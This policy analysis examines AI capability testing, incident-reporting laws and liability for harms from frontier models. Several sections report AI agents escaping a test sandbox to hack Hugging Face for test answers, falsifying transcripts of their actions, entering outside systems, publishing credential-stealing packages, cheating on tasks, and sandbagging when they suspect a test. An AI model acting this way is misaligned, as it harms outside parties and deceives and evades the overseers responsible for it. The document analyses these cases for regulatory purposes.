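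The quality of the evidence also depends on which danger is being tested. In a hacking test, the evaluators can see whether the model broke in. In a biological test, they cannot let anyone make a pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes or ask experts to grade the model's advice. A human uplift trial, which compares people with and without the model's help, gives better evidence but takes longer. Khan finds no accepted way to measure the danger of loss of control or recursive self-improvement. She adds that even hacking and weapons tests lack agreed methods.

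Rare behavior is harder still to rule out. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If customers ran it 10 million times a day, it could misbehave up to 30,000 times a day. A million clean test runs would lower that figure to about 30, which might be tolerable for some failures but not for attempts to escape a developer's control.

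The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in ordinary use. That assumption is doubtful because recent models often suspect that someone is testing them. A model that notices a test might behave better than it would with a real customer, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Repeating the same test would not solve either problem, because the model could recognize it every time.

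A legal pass mark would therefore be risky if passing protected a developer from lawsuits or allowed it to drop its safeguards. Developers would also have a reason to train their models on tasks similar to the official test, which could raise scores without making the models safer. CAISI could keep some tests secret to prevent this, but a company that failed a secret test would find it hard to challenge the result. An independent reviewer with access to the test could check for errors on the company's behalf.

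A failing mark would be more useful, because a model that showed it could help make a weapon would have shown the ability even if it seemed to suspect a test. The law could then require stronger safeguards. It could also require some precautions regardless of the score, such as protecting the model's weights and limiting what it can do without a person's approval. An inspector can check these precautions without relying on the model to behave naturally.

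## Whether authorities would learn of a serious incident

Tests cannot rule out rare or hidden failures, so governments also need to learn when a model does something dangerous. In the summer of 2026, they learned of such incidents mostly because a company chose to disclose them or an outsider noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. California has the only American incident-reporting law for frontier models now in force, and it probably did not require companies to report most of these cases.

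### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting law has to specify which events must be reported, who must report them, to which authority, and by when. It also has to specify what the report must contain, who may read it, and who may investigate afterwards. A weakness in one of these provisions can make the others useless. For example, if the law requires only a two-sentence report, officials may not learn enough from it to act, however quickly it arrives.

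In California, a developer must report a serious incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more later, but does not have to.

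The office must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office does not have to review their reports. It may pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The state's public records law does not apply to developers' reports, so most Californians will see only an annual summary, which starts in 2027 and does not identify the companies.

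The July version of the FRONTIER Act would use a similar form, but the Commerce Department could require more information by regulation. The bill's daily fines would also apply to the smaller frontier developers that the state laws exempt from penalties.

### Where harm must come first

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. If a foreign government copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone died or was injured because of it. The same condition would apply if a developer lost control of a model. The third kind is harm from a catastrophe, which officials would presumably have heard about already.

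Only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, can be reportable before anyone is hurt. But the developer must first judge whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act keeps the same four kinds of incident but removes the harm condition from two of them, theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control. Either would be reportable as soon as the developer had reason to believe it had happened. The 72 hours would run from the moment the developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so the developer would have less room to delay while its lawyers debate the definition. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

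European law has a different problem. The reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act depends on what counts as a "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition of that term for finished AI products and never adapted it when they added rules for the models underneath. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

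- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

"Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damaged only data might not count. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

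The phrase "without undue delay" in Article 55 sets no number of days, but the voluntary code of practice does. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* gives the code's deadlines as five days for cybersecurity incidents and fifteen for serious harm, and Fortune (2026) gives two days for the most severe incidents.

### One incident under five texts

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, in an isolated environment and with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Public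 accounts mention no injuries or physical damage.

| Text | Closest trigger | Deadline | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Deception showing materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | 72 hours | Doubtful, even if the act had been in force |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | 72 hours | Doubtful, even if the act had been in force |
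| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious cybersecurity breach, under the Commission's guidelines | Without undue delay; five days under the code | Probably, because a released model took part |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Loss of control | 72 hours | Probably, if the bill had been law and a model involved exceeded 10^26 operations |

The incident caused no physical injury, which the state laws require for the loss-of-control category, and its damage was far from catastrophic, so it could qualify only under the deception category. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI has since reported that some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions, which makes deception much easier to show.

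KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That probably overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to provoke deception, while OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

It is harder to say whether the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena doubt it, because the harm to Hugging Face was far below that scale. A regulator could reply that California's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. But OpenAI would first decide whether a report was due, and if it decided that none was, the state might never see the evidence it needed to disagree.

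All three state laws also limit the reporting duty to frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act would. Public information does not establish whether the prototype's training took more than 10^26 operations. If it did not, and Sol's did, a company might have to report Sol's part in an attack that the prototype mainly carried out. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold but does not require it. SB 53, the California law, covers unreleased frontier models, so it does not matter there that OpenAI used the prototype only in-house.

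That fact could decide whether the incident had to be reported in Europe. The AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so it might not have covered an incident involving only the prototype. Sol's participation makes the Act much more likely to apply, although Sol was released while the incident was already under way. LawAI argues that once a released model triggers the duty to report, the provider must also report the role of any internal model, since an account that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" Article 55 requires.

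OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. It also told American law enforcement and other authorities, according to a company statement reported by KQED. So the relevant governments learned of this case, even though the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report and American law may not have required a report.

### The cases nobody had to report

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

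That last finding matters legally because, without deception or injury, none of the four kinds of incident in the state laws would apply, and Anthropic would not have to report the incident under any of them. Even the FRONTIER Act might not clearly require a report. The models did what the test asked of them, but in the wrong place, and a developer could call that a badly configured test rather than a loss of control.

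In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

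OpenAI filed an EU incident report on the German wiki that its agents took over in the spring. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because OpenAI had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before outside researchers made it public (Euronews, 2026). A wiki full of messages between agents fits neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm, so a company could easily have concluded that it did not have to report the episode.

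Some developers found incidents only after they looked for them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the Hugging Face disclosure, developers quickly identified similar cases at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If a company must report only the incidents it discovers, it has little reason to search its own records. A company that monitors its agents closely will also report more incidents than a careless one, and may look worse as a result.

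### California's attempt to widen the definition

On 18 September, Governor Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with Executive Order N-9-26. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, he told two state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53 by 16 November, including an expanded definition of reportable incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order did not itself change what developers must report, which only the legislature can do.

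The agencies' report, published on 18 November, recommends expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the bills could take effect immediately if passed in a special session, but that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

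LawAI has published a detailed proposal for that law. Its main idea is to replace judgments about risk with events that an engineer can observe. A developer would have to report each of the following when it happened, whether or not anyone was harmed:

- unauthorized access to, or theft or modification of, the weights of an unreleased model
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own
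- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Under this definition, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic could not have cited the absence of deception as a reason not to report. The RubyGems incident would probably qualify too. The proposal would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so a developer could not avoid reporting them by failing to look.

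The duty would apply to every general-purpose model a frontier developer trains, including those below the computing threshold. LawAI expects models below the threshold to surpass today's frontier models as training becomes more efficient. The wider coverage would also end the uncertainty over OpenAI's prototype. The Office of Emergency Services could add more kinds of incident by regulation.

Matias and Zhang would extend incident reporting beyond frontier developers. They point to University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a self-spreading malicious program. Possibly no frontier developer would know about such an attack, let alone be responsible for reporting it. A wider duty could cover companies that run AI agents, but that would include many thousands of businesses, most of which have no staff who study model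 behavior.

Even if the word "new" in the July FRONTIER Act's preemption clause spared SB 53 as it stands, the clause would almost certainly block California's later amendments to it. Developers would then owe federal reports under a definition of an incident that is broader than California's current one but narrower than LawAI's. The bill's rulemaking section does not let the Commerce Department add new kinds of incident. Trahan's November revision would apparently let California keep a broader definition.

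### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. LawAI wants developers to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. This would let regulators learn from a failure before it kills anyone. In Europe, LawAI would limit the duty to near misses that indicate a material increase in the risk a model poses.

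One objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle, because AI agents may produce many small failures. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day in-house, and an agent sidesteps a control in one of every 10,000. If each case needed its own report, the developer would file 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. Five such developers would file more than 180,000 a year.

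For comparison, NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has had five decades to develop ways of sorting them. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services would have to review every report a developer sent. After reading many reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file, an employee could easily miss one about stolen model weights.

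This is a good argument against requiring a separate report on every failure, but it does little to justify the current definition. A legislature could require a prompt report when a model reaches a system outside its developer's control or when someone takes its weights, and ask for quarterly counts of failures that the developer contained. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest allowing slower, periodic reporting for many events and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. A company still dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice and explain later.

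Under SB 53, large developers send California periodic summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. A developer can tell the state less by examining its models less carefully. LawAI proposes requiring quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has chosen to study it, and an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially above the last reported level.

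### Who finds out what happened

Officials usually receive an incident report before anyone knows why the incident happened. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident left unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. A report could omit all of these answers and still meet California's requirements. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

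OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the models' actions. It also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess the models' behavior and publish the terms of their engagement. This was more openness than the law required, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, and a company with more to hide could decline outside review altogether.

cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by a European think tank, contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can also criticize the regulator. LawAI would instead give investigative powers to the Office of Emergency Services. The office could compel records and testimony, examine a company's systems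 with outside experts, and publish what it found. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

Such an office would need to hire people who can understand the evidence. California may have some, because a law Newsom signed in September creates a framework for certifying IVOs. But an IVO that had approved a developer's safeguards should not investigate their failure, since it would be examining its own mistake.

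Investigators also need to be able to warn others. If an agent escaped one company's test environment through a flaw in widely used software, other developers might have the same flaw. SB 53 does not let officials alert them. LawAI proposes that officials warn exposed companies confidentially, share information with other states and the federal government, and publish findings without naming the developer. These measures would spread useful information faster, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and a detailed incident report could show an attacker where to find the flaw.

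The European AI Office might also tell American officials about incidents that American law does not cover, provided the company had reported them to the office. The AI Act allows the office to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### Protection for companies that report

Companies have good reason to fear that a report will become evidence against them. Aviation has addressed this problem for pilots since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the event was a crime or an accident. NASA runs the system and removes the names, so the agency that punishes pilots does not learn from the report who broke the rule.

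LawAI proposes a safe harbor of this kind for AI developers in Europe. The code of practice already says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could also promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, or a new law could protect them from sanctions. But a company might then escape punishment for a reckless test just by reporting it promptly. The aviation rule limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations, but a large organization's recklessness is harder to distinguish from an accident than a pilot's choice to ignore an instruction.

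A federal bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who also cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, includes a strong version of this protection. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* argues that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would also seek to improve the tracking of AI incidents.

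The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department decide which models pose significant risks, based on their capabilities or other thresholds. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain events, including a model trying to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access to a system, and an attempt to steal model weights that had a credible prospect of success. They would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make weapons they could not otherwise make, even if no one had yet used those capabilities.

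The bill excludes some behavior that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it. This exclusion probably would not have exempted OpenAI from reporting. The company could have argued that it had asked its models to hack, but it had not asked them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Anthropic would have a somewhat better argument, because its tests asked the models to break into systems they had been told were simulated.

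Moran's definition of a near miss is narrower than LawAI's and partly addresses the flooding problem. A developer would report a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a third party's action. If Hugging Face had blocked the models before they got in, OpenAI would still have had to report a serious attempt. If OpenAI's own monitoring had stopped them at the last moment, the near-miss clause would not have applied, although the clause on evading oversight might have.

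In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information in it to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Victims could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges, if they established the facts independently. An engineer's ordinary logs could still be used as evidence, because the protection for supporting documents covers only material created solely for the report.

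Under an exception to this protection, agencies could still use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department could therefore probably answer a report with export controls like those it imposed on Anthropic in June, one of the consequences a developer would fear most. Removing the exception would make reporting safer for companies but would leave officials unable to act on the dangers reported to them.

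A developer that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million a day. The Commerce Department could also subpoena records and witnesses, but the bill ties those powers to checking compliance with the reporting rules, so they may not support a full inquiry into why a model misbehaved. The bill does not expressly bar states from requiring their own reports, though it would exempt the federal reports from state and federal disclosure laws.

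### Whistleblowers as a second channel

When a company decides that it does not have to report an incident, authorities may learn of it only from an employee who disagrees. Existing state protections for these employees have gaps. SB 53's protections cover risk staff, so someone on OpenAI's security team who studied the escaped models would probably qualify. An engineer who maintained the test servers and noticed strange traffic might be protected only by California's general whistleblower law.

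The narrow definition of an incident also limits whistleblower protection. The act protects an employee who reports a violation of it, but if it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not violate it by keeping quiet. To be protected, the employee would instead need reasonable grounds to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. Illinois's wider protection would help the engineer who maintained the servers, but a good-faith complaint about an incident the law does not cover could still lead to a dispute. If legislators adopted LawAI's broader definition, they would strengthen these protections without having to amend the whistleblower sections.

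Congress could fill more of the gap by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. Obernolte and Lieu sponsored a companion bill in the House. The act would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry, including those at companies that train no frontier models. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to amount to a catastrophic risk.

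A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts or compulsory arbitration to remove these rights. That provision responds to agreements like OpenAI's, under which former employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI released former employees from those agreements in 2024.

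The Grassley bill would protect people who make reports to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, but it would not require the officials to act on those reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create an office to review reports but contains no protection for employees who make them. If Congress combined the two, an employee could report a concealed incident directly to the office that should have received the company's report. Neither bill would help authorities learn of incidents that nobody inside the company had noticed.

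## Who pays when an AI model causes serious harm

Incident reports may help officials prevent future accidents, but they don't compensate people who have already been hurt, and fines go to the government. To be compensated, those people have to sue for damages, which is money a court orders a defendant to pay for someone's losses.

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois provide for fines but do not let people hurt by a model sue under them. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also relied on civil penalties and injunctions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Anyone hurt by a frontier model must therefore sue under older law, mainly negligence and product liability.

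### Fines and a leading developer's revenue

Anthropic told investors that its annualized revenue, a measure that projects recent sales over a full year, would pass $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would be 0.002% of that amount, equivalent to $1.20 for a person who earns $60,000 a year.

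A daily penalty adds up faster. At the July FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost Anthropic 0.7% of its revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or 7% of revenue over a year. A company that took in $30 million a day from its newest model could still make money by paying that penalty and continuing to sell the model, so the bill's prison terms for willful violations may be the stronger threat.

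A $1 million fine is probably enough to make a company publish a document on time, but much too small to make it postpone a valuable release. If a model earns $10 billion a year, a week's delay costs the company about $190 million.

Private claims can cost far more. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Authors had accused the company of downloading pirated books, and it agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Copyright law sets a minimum award for each work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses. People injured by an AI model have no comparable statute.

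### A hospital attack under today's law

Suppose a man overseas with little technical skill wants to extort money from an American hospital. He uses a model made by Tern, a fictional developer, and splits the job into small requests that each look like ordinary security work. The model finds a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software and writes a program that locks the hospital's records. The hospital loses $60 million, and its emergency department closes for four days. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital 40 minutes farther away, and she dies. Nobody can find the attacker, so the patient's family and the first hospital sue Tern.

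In a negligence case, the plaintiffs would have to show that Tern owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

Neither plaintiff was Tern's customer. Courts generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care toward strangers. That expectation helps the family, but courts hesitate to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime, and Tern would argue that it only supplied a general-purpose tool.

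The hospital has another problem because most of its loss is financial. In many states, negligence law does not cover purely financial losses suffered by someone who had no contract or other special relationship with the defendant. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 against businesses that lost customers during a gas leak near Los Angeles. The hospital could argue that locking its records damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

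To prove a breach, the plaintiffs would have to show that Tern was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), expects courts to require such proof. Carelessness is difficult to prove while the industry is still working out which precautions are reasonable. The family would have a strong argument if Tern had promised in its safety framework to watch for harmless-looking requests that add up to an attack, then switched off the monitor to save money. The family would probably lose if Tern had used the same kind of monitor as its competitors and the attacker had slipped past it.

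The disclosure laws could help here, because the framework Tern had to publish would be evidence of what the company knew and which precautions it considered necessary.

The plaintiffs would also have to prove that Tern's carelessness made a difference. Tern would reply that the attacker could have gotten the same help from a rival's model or from free hacking tools, and that the hospital had ignored a security update for months. Logs of the attacker's requests might show how much the model had done, but not what he could have done without it.

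Tern's last defense would be that the attacker, not Tern, caused the harm. Someone else's deliberate crime can relieve a careless party of liability for an injury. It usually does not if the crime is the danger that made the act careless, as when a landlord leaves a building's front door broken after a series of burglaries. If Tern's system card had reported test results showing that the model could break into corporate networks, the company could hardly call this attack unforeseeable. A developer's lawyers might therefore want it to test less, though a plaintiff could then argue that the lack of testing was itself careless.

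The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if one of Tern's own agents had broken into the hospital during a test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, because no criminal's actions would come between the company's conduct and the harm. They also might not have to explain how the model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

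Product liability offers a second route. Under a rule known as strict liability, a manufacturer can sometimes be liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. But the plaintiffs would first have to convince the court that Tern's model is a product. Customers use it over the internet, and McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software supplied as a service has typically carried less liability than products have.

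They would then have to identify a defect. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which in practice is close to proof of carelessness. The family might propose a stricter filter on hacking requests. Tern would answer that it would also have blocked hospitals' security staff, who need the same help to find flaws before criminals do. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose true strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful.

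The hospital's claim would most likely fail because its losses are mainly financial. The family's claim would probably get further, but then fail for lack of proof that Tern was careless or that its model made the attack possible.

If the attacker had reached the model through another company's app, the plaintiffs could sue that company too, and perhaps the cloud provider that hosted it. Suing is harder when the model is open-weight, because the original developer may have no usage logs, and whoever removed the safeguards may be as hard to find as the attacker.

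### Chatbot injury cases

The most important early ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

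By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm sues AI companies, argues that while Congress is deadlocked, existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what new legislation would.

These cases are a weak guide to what would happen to Tern. In most of them the victim was using the chatbot, so the company could see the conversation and no criminal was involved. The attack on the hospital hurt people who had never dealt with Tern. The states may investigate a case closer to that situation. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

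### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

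The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue a business over unlawful practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, including computer systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the summer's break-ins and several smaller episodes, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It also relies heavily on company leaders' warnings about catastrophe.

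To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 in a doctors' association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna, so this part of the case is plausible. But the remedy they want is much more ambitious. Judges often order a company to stop a particular harmful practice, whereas this order would halt an industry's main line of research because of harms that have mostly not happened yet.

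Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so a hospital that had already suffered an attack would receive no money even from a complete victory.

### Bills that would make it easier to sue

The most detailed liability bill in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products and let people sue the systems' developers in federal court. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King have cosponsored it since March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action. Like other pending bills, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

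The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create claims for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable for the last of these even if it had "exercised all possible care".

Tern would lose several defenses. It could no longer argue that software is not a product. The strict liability claim covers products that are dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which would make it harder for Tern to put all the blame on the attacker. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances if the harm was the kind that defects ordinarily cause. If Tern had violated a safety law meant to prevent this danger, the court would have to treat the model as defective, but complying with such a law would not protect the company. The family would still have to prove that the defect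 caused the death.

The bill might help the hospital less than the family. It counts financial injury as harm, which would solve the hospital's main problem under negligence law, and it refers to harm to businesses. But only attorneys general, individuals and their representatives, and classes of individuals may sue under it. In 2012 the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. If a court read this bill the same way, the hospital could not sue in its own name. The bill's sponsors could fix that by letting businesses sue too.

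The bill also covers far more than frontier models. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions or recommendations, which could include a navigation app. If a victim could not sue the developer because it was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, whoever deployed the system could be liable instead. A small clinic that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computer might be liable for defects it had no way to find. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* raises as another fairness problem.

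In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley accuse AI companies of rushing products to market without designing them for safety. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which endorsed the bill, argues that strong product liability makes companies think about safety throughout design and development. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the bill and another by Hawley would set back American AI and the economy.

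There are good arguments for and against strict liability, and which are stronger depends on the kind of harm. Developers earn only part of the value of a useful model, because much of the rest goes to patients and businesses. Under strict liability, however, developers would pay for all the harm the model's defects caused, so they might hold back some models that would do more good than harm. This concern is weaker for catastrophic risks, because the people exposed to them include millions who never chose to use the model and gained little from it.

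The incidents of summer 2026 led to more proposals. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wants the makers of an agent to be responsible if they build it recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room. That harm is almost the same as in the Tern case.

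Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because it generally means ignoring a serious risk that the company knew about or that was obvious. The bill would help some victims if it added a federal claim to existing ones, but it would help Tern if it replaced them. At the hearing where Hawley promoted his plan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the flexibility of the common law but urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers.

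Trahan released a draft of her own, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The hospital and the patient's family are such third parties. Also on 7 October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

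In September, before their talks on a bipartisan bill stalled, senators discussed a "duty of care" that would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Such a duty would help victims directly only if they could sue to enforce it. If only the government could enforce it, it would work more like the safety standards in other federal bills.

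| Proposal | Latest known status | Effect on the case against Tern |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In committee in the Senate | Helps the family considerably; the hospital may be unable to sue |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in fall 2026 | Helps only if Tern was reckless |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released 7 October 2026 | Meant to help outsiders such as both plaintiffs |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Mainly an academic proposal | None, because the harm was too small |
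| Mandatory insurance | Not required by any of the three state laws | Ensures that money is available if the plaintiffs win |
| RISE Act | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025; not enacted | None, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client |
| Illinois shield bill, SB 3444 | Not enacted | None, because the harm was too small |

### European product law

European victims are about to get some of the advantages the AI LEAD Act would give Americans. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised product liability directive, which covers software, into national law. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A third party's contribution to the damage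 does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

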